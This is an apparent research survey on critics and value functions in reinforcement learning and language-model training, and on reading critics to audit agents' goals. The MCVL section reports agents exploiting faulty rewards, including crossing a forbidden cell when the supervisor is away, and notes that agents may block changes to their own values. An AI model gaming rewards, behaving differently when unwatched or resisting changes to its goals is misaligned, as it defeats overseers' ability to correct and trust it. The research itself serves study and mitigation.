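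TD learning has an advantage over Monte Carlo methods when a task requires new combinations of familiar steps. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), agents had to move boxes around a grid. As the number of boxes grew, only the DQN still had meaningful success in unfamiliar arrangements, but its success rate also fell to 0 percent with four boxes.

Critics for language models and robots can give poor estimates. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a standard critic with one that generates text to reach its estimate. The gap between them widened on problems further from the training data, and on one set of harder mathematics problems the generative critic's squared error was less than half the standard critic's. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic whose estimate did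 not drop at the step where a solution went wrong. In robot training, *WCM* (2026) reports that replacing a critic's estimates with zero everywhere improved performance in unfamiliar conditions, which suggests that the critic had overfitted.

Lyle and colleagues' own remedy is distillation, training a fresh network to copy the finished one, so that the copy never has to fit the jagged early targets. In Atari games, such copies changed their choices less when the researchers disturbed the image, and copies of PPO policies did better on new levels in several Procgen games. But distillation is unlikely to remove a proxy. A copy of the CoinRun critic would learn from the same levels, where the coin is always at the wall, and from value estimates that already don't depend on the coin.

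## Whether the critic steers what the agent does

A critic can affect an agent's behaviour by training its policy, by scoring options while the agent acts, or by deciding which experience the agent learns from. In CoinRun, the critic was used only to train the policy, which then ran straight through the wall that the critic valued. This result doesn't settle how much a critic steers a policy during training, or what happens in agents that still use a critic when they act.

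### Training a policy with an inaccurate critic

In its simplest use, a critic supplies a baseline. The algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the return, and the sign of the difference determines whether the action becomes more or less likely. A wrong baseline makes the updates noisier but does not change their average. For the coin-flipping agent in state B of the corridor, stepping right is worth about 0.66 and stepping left about 0.39. Before scaling by the step size, each update adds half the difference between return and baseline to the policy's preference for right after a step right, and subtracts it after a step left.

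| Baseline | Update after stepping right | Update after stepping left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (correct) | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 0 | +0.33 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| 10 | −4.67 | +4.81 | +0.07 |

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others by the same total. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that rewards from before an action cancel out of its average update. The same argument applies to any number that does not depend on the action.

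Bootstrapping removes this protection because it uses the critic's estimate for the next state in place of later rewards. If the critic rated A at 1 instead of 0.43, stepping left from B would have an estimated value of 0.9, and the policy would learn to go left. How much the critic's errors can distort the policy therefore depends on λ, which sets the relative weight of the critic's estimates and the actual rewards.

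Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, measured how good such critics are. They trained simulated robots with PPO and a related algorithm. On a two-legged walker, the value network predicted its training targets well, but its estimates were off by about 50 percent from the true values. A much better baseline, fitted to five million samples, would have removed far more noise from the updates. Yet agents trained with no baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the value network.

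A more accurate critic can help further. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, searched among slightly altered copies of the value network for one that fitted the returns more closely, and the resulting policies earned more reward. Critics do not always help, though, as with the robots in *WCM* that did better without their critic's estimates.

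### What an actor and a critic each learn

When the actor and critic are separate networks, they learn to represent different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on the Procgen games and estimated how much information the networks' activations contained about several quantities, comparing separate networks with a single shared one.

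| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states follow one another | −96% | +324% |

An imaginary assembly line illustrates why the agent and the critic need different information. The agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, while the value under the best policy depends on how many parts are left. A network that kept only what the critic needs would discard the information about defects, making a good policy impossible. Separate networks also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

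The critic still influenced the actor, although the two networks were connected only through the advantage estimates. When the researchers gave the critic an extra training objective, the actor's activations often changed in the same direction. In PPO, the policy had moved towards situations whose observations contained more of the value information the critic used, but the actor extracted about the same share of that information as before.

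This generally lowered performance. The critic had drawn the policy towards experience that suited the critic's prediction task, which the reward function did not reward. This is evidence that the critic steered the policy during training, but only diffusely, and it does not show that the policy adopted whatever the critic rated highly.

### Language models trained without a critic

Early reinforcement learning for language models mostly used PPO with a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

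Â = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Every word in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage, so a sound first step in a wrong solution gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. If all four answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

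DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is especially hard when the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO with λ at its usual 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO. Tuning closed the gap but took extra computation. GRPO also saves the memory that the critic, a second large network, would occupy.

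R1's success shows that a model does not need a critic, even in training, to pursue correct answers competently. Whatever goals such a model has must be in the policy. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that training without a critic still involves something like value. To compute each weight change, the algorithm passes a signal backwards through the network, from later words to earlier ones. In an idealised model whose outputs vary smoothly, this signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function, which is how much the expected return would change if the internal state changed slightly. Real models choose discrete words, so the match is only approximate, and it is closer when the model is nearly certain of each word. Because the signal exists only while the weights are changing, neither the finished model nor an observer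 can use it as they could use a critic's estimates.

### A critic that made answers shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that a biased critic can change behaviour in a way the reward does not favour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A program checked only the final answer, so length did not affect the reward, but with ordinary PPO the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

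The researchers traced this to their having started the critic, following common practice, as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. The copy gave low scores to unfinished answers, so its estimates rose as an answer went on, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.1 at each of the last four steps. With λ at 0.95, the first of those steps gets an advantage of about 0.37 and the last only 0.1. Early words therefore looked better than they were, and the researchers attributed the shortening to this bias.

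Their remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions settle. It also uses different values of λ for the two networks. The critic learns from the actual final reward, because at λ = 0.95 a reward a hundred words later keeps only 0.6 percent of its weight. The policy keeps a λ below 1, which reduces noise. These are the percentages of AIME problems (from an American mathematics competition) that each version solved on a single attempt, with the same limit on length:

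| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without the separate values of λ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

When longer answers were allowed, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. Correcting the critic also stopped the collapse in answer length, which is unusually direct evidence that a critic can steer a policy even when it is used only in training. However, the critic's bias made the model worse at mathematics rather than giving it a new aim that it pursued competently.

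The same company's *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added several changes, including a λ that moves closer to 1 for longer answers. It scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, against 50 for DAPO, a leading method without a critic, and reached DAPO's score in 60 percent of the training steps. Without the critic's preliminary training, it scored 11. Part of its lead over DAPO came from a change separate from the critic, which was training the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that change, it scored 54.

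### When a critic is worth its cost

Critics for language models remain unreliable. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict the success of the same fixed model. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between repeated runs. One suggested reason is that such a critic must produce its estimate in a single pass, however much reasoning the problem needs. A critic that first writes out its reasoning improved with size. It was also given the size and recent average reward of the model it was judging, since the value of a partial solution depends on which model will finish it. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about the model it was judging.

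A critic's estimate can also fail to drop when an answer goes wrong. In one example from *TPPO* (2026), the estimate rose by 0.036 over a stretch where the model's chance of success fell, as measured by letting the model finish the solution many times. *TPPO* proposes a critic that builds each estimate by adding changes to the previous one, which improved results in mathematics, number puzzles and scientific coding.

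Whether to use a critic at all depends largely on how many attempts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe an update by how well it points in the direction that would really improve the policy:

expected agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of attempts per update, c is the agreement that unlimited attempts would give, and ν (nu) is the amount of noise. Relying on a critic lowers ν, but the critic's errors can also lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 16 attempts per update, agreement is 0.30 for PPO and 0.13 for GRPO. With 4,096, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two methods have equal agreement at 1,500 attempts.

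The experiments broadly followed this pattern. The table shows the results at the largest number of attempts tested, which was 65,536 for the simulated machines, 4,096 for mathematics and 2,048 for the computer terminal tasks.

| Task | PPO leans heavily on its critic | Moderately | Lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead | Tie | Tie |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie | PPO ahead | PPO ahead |
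| Mathematics | GRPO ahead | Tie | Tie |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie | Tie |

PPO generally did better than GRPO when there were few attempts. GRPO needed more attempts to catch up on longer and more complex tasks, but used less computation once it had. The terminal comparison is the weakest because it had only one training run per setting.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed value functions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that a value function lets a model learn without waiting for the end of a task. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model that abandons a line of reasoning after a thousand steps could learn immediately not to start on it. When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts about predicting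 reward from partial solutions, Sutskever replied that such doubts showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He expected value functions to be used, but thought that anything they make possible could also be done without them, "just more slowly".

Wei and colleagues' results mostly fit that claim, although in HalfCheetah more attempts had not yet closed the gap. Two policies with equal scores may also generalise differently, as the policy and critic did in CoinRun.

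Sutskever suggested that value functions play a larger role in people, and he likened emotions to one. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. If emotions do work like a critic, the man's critic had been guiding his choices as he made them, and losing it did more than slow his learning.

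### Consulting the critic while acting

If an agent uses its critic to choose actions, as the DQN does, changing the critic's estimates can change the agent's behaviour without further training. The critic's influence is harder to isolate when a policy or a search also helps determine the action. For example, searching further ahead helped KataGo avoid some of the traps that its critic missed, and TD-MPC2's planning partly compensates for its critic's overestimates.

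An actor can also lag behind the critic that trains it. *CGAR* (2022) compares the two to a student and a teacher, because training moves the actor towards actions the critic rates highly, but the actor has usually not caught up. The paper proposes letting the critic guide the choice of action, arguing that the critic should do at least as well as the actor. That holds only if the critic ranks the available actions correctly, and critics often overrate actions that are rare in their training data. The same agent can therefore behave differently depending on which network chooses its actions.

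Language models can also use a critic at run time. In value-guided search, a critic scores partial solutions and the model continues the most promising ones. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applied this to a small DeepSeek model already trained with PPO. The search gave better results than taking a majority vote among complete answers, so the critic added something that PPO had not put into the policy. PPO training had also narrowed the range of solutions. Given 32 attempts at a problem, the original model was more likely than the PPO-trained one to find at least one correct answer.

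DeepSeek had less success with guided search. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it tried the method early in R1's development, but the value model was too hard to train for the language model to keep improving through search. Editing the critic should redirect agents that use guided search, largely as the critic view predicts. The size of the effect depends on what the policy proposes and how far ahead the search looks before relying on the critic.

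### Using current values to screen new experience

A learned estimate can also decide what an agent will become. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that refuses to learn from experience if doing so would lead to behaviour that its current estimates score worse. The aim is to stop it from exploiting a faulty reward. Besides a critic Q, the agent has a reward model R, a network that learns to predict the reward for each step. Together they score a course of action over n steps:

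score = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

For every new step of experience, the algorithm (MCVL) does the following:

1. It compares the reward received with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, it stores the experience and carries on.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
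3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores both with the current, frozen estimates.
4. It stores the experience if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The researchers tested this as a wrapper around a double DQN in four small grid worlds and around TD3 on three simulated robots. In each task, the reward the agent received could differ from the intended one.

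| Task | Intended behaviour | Fault in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays 5 points, and collecting them repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
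| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hitting the ground hard at speed earns a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running with the front close to the ground earns a bonus |

Over ten runs per task, the ordinary learners exploited these faults. MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, though its HalfCheetah average was slightly lower. It reached good performance sooner in three of the grid worlds. An agent that stopped learning before it encountered the faults did much worse on the robot tasks, so MCVL's success did not come only from leaving the agent unchanged.

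Looking ahead was essential, because a version that compared the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent the exploits. In these agents, the policy changed only after the critic had begun to assign high value to the new behaviour, and by then the estimates were too high to rule it out.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the score is. If it is never more than ε away from the true return, accepting a piece of experience can make the forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, compared with leaving it out. When the simulation of the environment is exact and there are enough test runs, the error is at most

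ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. The grid-world experiments typically used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. If the reward model were off by at most 0.01 and the critic by at most 1, ε would be about 0.37, and a single acceptance could cost about 0.74. The researchers expect the real loss to be smaller, because both policies face the same errors, which partly cancel. But the bound covers one decision at a time, and small losses could add up over thousands.

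MCVL also needs clean data to start from. For the grid worlds, the researchers first trained the agent in versions without the fault. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they rarely trigger the bonus. Without this initial training in Box Moving, MCVL behaved like the ordinary learner, but 300 steps of it were enough for every run to succeed. Tomato Watering also needed a simulation in which the bucket did not mislead the agent. Adding more supervisors to Absent Supervisor, a purely visual change, made detection less reliable. The checks made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

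Most of the protection seems to come from the reward model. In the grid worlds, the critic's estimate has a weight of only 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, in the score. The researchers also tried an agent that accepted all experience but learned from the predictions of a frozen reward model. This agent matched the one with the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but it failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where MCVL succeeded.

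Byrnes had predicted that an agent which scores plans by its present desires might try to block changes to those desires. MCVL is designed to do this, whether the estimates it protects are good or bad. If the reward model has already learned to value the wrong thing, such as the boosts that a boat in a racing game can collect forever without finishing, MCVL's check on changes will let the agent keep pursuing it.

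## What reading a value function reveals about an agent's goals

MCVL protects whatever an agent's estimates already favour, so developers who use it need to know what those estimates favour. If the agent has a separate critic, they can change one feature of a state, keep the rest fixed and record how the critic's estimate changes. In October 2026, Naderi and colleagues published counterfactual tests of this kind on the critic of their PPO agent in Crafter.

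### Testing the Crafter critic

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a ripe plant and mining a diamond. Each gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent achieves it in an episode. The agent also gets a reward of 0.1 for every point of health it recovers and −0.1 for every point it loses. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and mining iron requires a stone pickaxe.

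The researchers froze the agent after 10 billion steps of training and had it play 10,000 new episodes. For the diamond test, they took the state just before the agent mined its first diamond in an episode and made four versions of it, one for each combination of having or lacking the diamond and the iron pickaxe. They expected the critic to rate the version with both highest. The other tests were similar. The last column shows how often random estimates would match the expected result.

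| Test | Expected result | States | Matched | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | Highest with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | Higher if the plant is ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water | Water in view adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Food | A cow in view adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

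These rates are far above chance, but a critic could pass the diamond and iron tests without learning how the features work together. For example, a critic that simply added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe would rate the four versions 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It would pass every time without having learned that the diamond is useless without the pickaxe. The results therefore don't establish Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the critic had learned when a diamond is collectable. A stricter test would check that the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison, so they are better evidence that the critic combines features, despite their lower scores.

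The researchers also ran the tests on earlier versions of the network. The results were erratic before the agent had collected any diamonds. Once it began collecting them, the critic matched the expected ordering more often.

### The inventory shortcut

The critic's estimate starts high in each episode and falls towards zero as the agent works through the achievements. This is broadly correct, because each achievement gives a reward only once. But the network has no memory, so it has to estimate the remaining reward from the current state. The researchers suspected that it relied on the inventory, the list of tools and materials the agent is carrying.

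To check, they took two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1 percent of episodes, the estimate for both states was lower with the later inventory than with the earlier one.

The same shortcut seems to explain why the critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone in it if the agent had a wood pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to mine stone. Suppose an agent will make its first pickaxe on the 10th step from now and mine its first stone on the 15th. With γ at 0.99, the rewards for these are worth 0.91 + 0.87 = 1.78. An agent that already has the pickaxe and mines its first stone on the fifth step can expect only 0.96, because it has already collected the reward for the pickaxe. Leaving later rewards aside, the lower value is therefore correct for the agent with the pickaxe.

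The forecast is wrong for the edited state, though. If a researcher deletes a pickaxe that the agent made earlier, the game will not reward the agent for making a second one, but the critic's input doesn't show that the agent ever had the first. Counterfactual edits can easily create states that never occur in normal play, and the critic's estimates for those states may be a poor guide to anything else.

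At this stage of training, this agent made an iron pickaxe in about 97 percent of episodes, but someone who read its value estimates as desires would conclude that it likes having an empty inventory.

### Why so many episodes ended in lava

The agent ended 69.0 percent of the 10,000 episodes by entering lava, and 78.0 percent of the episodes in which it had mined a diamond. Entering lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas starving or losing a fight reduces the reward by 0.1 for each point of health lost along the way. Once few achievements remain, most of the remaining reward comes from losing and regaining health. A point lost now and regained 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. Continuing can therefore be worth less than 0, the value of ending the episode.

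The critic's estimates fit this explanation. They were negative in 71.8 percent of the states just before the agent entered lava. In 99.2 percent of these states, the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below, although in 57.2 percent it still had full health. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent was avoiding the losses ahead. A second agent, which they trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, no longer ended episodes this way and did much better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a plant.

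The penalty would also have taught the agent not to walk into lava by mistake, so its effect does not show how many of the original deaths were accidents. The 71.8 percent figure needs to be compared with how often the estimate is negative when the agent is nowhere near lava. That may be often, because the estimate stays close to zero for most of a long episode.

The deaths were obvious from the agent's behaviour, but the critic helped explain them. The likely reason was that, once the achievements ran out, the agent would lose more reward than it gained by staying alive. Designers could use that information, because the fault was in the reward function they had written.

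### Looking for a goal nobody has guessed

Naderi and colleagues wrote the expected orderings knowing both the reward and the rules of the game. They tested diamonds together with iron pickaxes because they knew that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. An auditor who did not know what an agent had learned to pursue would have to try every feature. Crafter's observations use 18 textures for the surroundings and 16 for the inventory and the agent's condition, which makes 34 features and 561 pairs. A program could easily test all of these, but nobody has a complete list of features to change for a robot with a camera.

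The inventory result is more encouraging, because the researchers did not set out to find it. They saw the estimate fall during an episode, looked at the states where it fell, and designed a test. Even so, they could interpret the fall only because they knew the game's rewards run out. All the main results also come from a single training run.

### Tracing the estimate back through the network

An older approach starts from the network's internal activations instead of a list of hypotheses. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent on CoinRun and traced its value estimate back to a hidden layer. They used integrated gradients, which gradually raises the layer's activations from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the estimate. These contributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate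 with the layer at zero. They then grouped the activations into a few detectors, which mostly responded to recognisable things such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

This explained some odd estimates. At one point, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network had misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

The researchers checked their labels for the detectors by editing the network so that later layers ignored the buzzsaw detector. Buzzsaws then caused the agent to fail 12.8 percent of levels instead of 0.4 percent, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2 percent of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

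The policy and the value estimate were two outputs of the same network, so the edit affected both. The result shows that a detector found by studying the value estimate also mattered for behaviour, but not that the agent acted on the estimate.

Attribution becomes ambiguous when two features always appear together. Every level ended with both a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that if the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both produce the same estimate with different attributions. A positive attribution to coins in ordinary levels is therefore weak evidence that the critic would value a coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the wall only because they moved the coin.

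The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers judged what share of the detectors in each network made sense. Their ratings ranged from 4 to 53 percent for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70 to 96 percent for networks trained on 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and the researchers describe their explanation, that varied training produces interpretable features, as highly unproven.

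### Recovering a reward from a trained network

Counterfactual tests and attribution both describe value, which mixes ends with means. To isolate the reward, one can subtract the discounted value of the next state. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, applied this step to neural networks. Their algorithm studies an expert's recorded behaviour without seeing any rewards. It fits a Q-function on the assumption that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), and then computes

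r = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the actions available in the next state. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation because this kind of agent gets a bonus for varying its behaviour.

On the simulated robot Hopper, the recovered rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true ones. An agent trained with IQ-Learn on a single demonstration scored 3,546, about the same as the expert's 3,533. This is good evidence that the subtraction can work outside toy examples, at least for a competent expert in a simulator. Garg and colleagues note that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in a different environment.

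IQ-Learn, however, builds a new Q-function from behaviour instead of reading an existing critic, so the Hopper result shows how much an observer can learn from behaviour alone. An agent's own critic may be less helpful, because the subtraction can return the designer's reward even when the critic misdirects the agent, as in the combination lock.

The subtraction also requires the next state, which an auditor can get by running the environment or a model of it. Letcher and colleagues could recover the dynamics from Q-values only because they knew the rewards. Someone who has only the critic has one equation with two unknowns, the rewards and the dynamics.

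### Treating a language model's scores as values

In text generation, the dynamics are trivial, because the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, used this to extract a reward from language models that had only learned to predict text. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that these scores are a Q-function that best explains the training text, so they treat them as Q-values and apply the same subtraction as IQ-Learn, without further training.

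Over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel. With the scale set to 1, this leaves

total reward = log( probability of the answer ) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the recovered reward ranks answers by how likely the model is to give them. If one answer has a probability of 0.02 and another 0.005, the usual formula for converting rewards into preferences gives an 80 percent chance of preferring the first, or 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005).

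The rewards for individual words mean less, because training on text constrains only the words' probabilities, and different scores can give the same probabilities. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent, and scores of 7 and 6 give the same result. But adding 5 to both scores raises the recovered reward for whichever word comes next by 5 and lowers the reward for the previous word by 5. Potential-based shaping creates the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could recover the true reward even with complete knowledge of how the expert behaves.

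A weaker result holds for comparisons between answers, assuming that the ideal writer behind the training text is optimal for some true reward, apart from a controlled amount of randomness. The preference probabilities implied by the recovered reward then differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where H is the length of the answer and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any word. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative for a 1,000-word answer only if ε is below 0.002.

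Li and colleagues report that the recovered reward rated answers better than a language model asked to act as judge, and that it could also beat reward models trained on human ratings. These results show that it can predict which answers people prefer, but they don't establish whether it describes anything the model pursues. Its ranking of answers comes entirely from the model's own output probabilities, so it restates the policy as a reward.

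*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a practical reason for caution, finding that rewards computed from a model's output probabilities generalise worse to unfamiliar text than rewards from a separate output layer. When training raises one answer's probability-based reward, the effect on another answer depends on the specific words in both, so the reward for an answer that makes the same point in different words may rise very little.

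### Value signals inside language models

A language model without a critic might still represent its chances of success internally, much as Gwern's lever-pulling network must have tracked which lever was giving rewards. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched for this signal in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. As a model reads or writes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a probe, here a small two-layer network, to turn one layer's hidden state into a single value estimate.

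The probe learned by TD, as many critics do. Training moved each estimate towards the estimate at the next word, and the last one towards 1 if the model's final answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong. The researchers then removed the least important neurons from the probe's input and found that it predicted success about as well with less than 1 percent of the neurons as with all of them. They called the remaining neurons value neurons.

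Before the model began its answer, the value neurons were only modestly accurate at predicting whether it would be correct. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a question the model will answer correctly above one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons' AUC averaged 0.67, even with the number of neurons chosen to give the best result. Predicting from the length of the question alone gave an average of 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons. By the end of an answer, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8.

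To see whether a model depends on these neurons, the researchers set 1 percent of the neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of math problems. They repeated this for four early layers. The table gives the averages.

| Neurons set to zero | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons selected by a probe for predicting the next word | 76.4% |
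| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons selected by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The effect of removing value neurons varied by layer and by task. Accuracy fell to 37.0 percent when they were removed from one layer and to 1.2 percent when they were removed from another. Setting one layer's value neurons to zero lowered accuracy on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

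Xu and colleagues describe these interventions as preliminary. A probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large, so removing them could damage the model generally. The factual-recall tests only partly address this, because a recalled fact is usually short but a small disturbance at every word could add up over a long solution.

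The researchers also looked for neurons that track the TD error. They divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph to estimate its chance of success there. They used the change in this estimate from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. They then trained a second probe to predict large changes, again from a small share of the neurons, which they called dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain.

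Using this signal to choose between paragraphs improved accuracy on MATH500. Three models solved an average of 72.3 percent of the problems when they wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one that the second probe rated highest, compared with 66.1 percent when they chose among the four at random. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a similar signal in other models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. In that paper, a classifier could judge from a model's internal states whether its reasoning was correct, and the classifier transferred well between subjects.

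These results don't identify the model's goal. Xu and colleagues defined the reward as a correct answer, so their probe estimates expected success at a task they chose. If they had rewarded short answers instead, the same procedure would have trained a probe for expected brevity. A model that was trying to give wrong answers would also benefit from representing which answers are right. The zeroing experiment suggests that the model needs these neurons to solve mathematics problems, but a model can need information about expected success without having success as its goal. It would be better evidence of a goal if amplifying the signal for some outcome made the model work towards that outcome in new situations.

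### The argument that goals cannot be probed

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measurement of this kind can objectively identify a goal. They argue that two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realizability, so a probe that works on one system may fail on the other.

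They also argue that a goal depends partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese while internally representing only something yellow. Goals can also be more or less specific. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted just to win, or to win in under an hour, and it is hard to say in general how a measurement should tell such goals apart.

To illustrate the first argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Neither type did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals.

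The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifier failed to extract the task from the weights. The weights do contain that information if the two tasks call for different answers, because anyone could then identify a network's task by running it on examples from both. Raw weights are also an awkward input because, in a network with hidden neurons, swapping two of them along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier might explain the failure. Most probes, including those of Xu and colleagues, use activations instead of weights. The small networks also only sorted data points, so calling their tasks goals is a stretch.

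Multiple realizability is less of a problem for a critic's output than for hidden neurons. Training determines what the output represents, so two critics with entirely different internal mechanisms still estimate the same kind of quantity. The other two arguments apply in full. In CoinRun's training levels, the estimates would look the same whether the critic was tracking the coin, the wall or the end of the level.

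Rajcic and Søgaard are just as sceptical about inferring goals from behaviour. They mainly criticise the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. They point out that wandering at random and looking for cheese are indistinguishable in a maze without cheese. When several agents respond to one another, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese as high a score as one that always finds it.

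Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful in suitable settings. If so, reading a critic is useful insofar as it improves predictions of what an agent will do, which researchers can measure.

### A test with hidden goals

One team could train many agents, each rewarded for reaching a different kind of object, and keep the rewards secret. A second team would watch the agents in ordinary levels. A third would watch the same levels but could also read the agents' critics. The second and third teams would then predict which object each agent will go for in new levels where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

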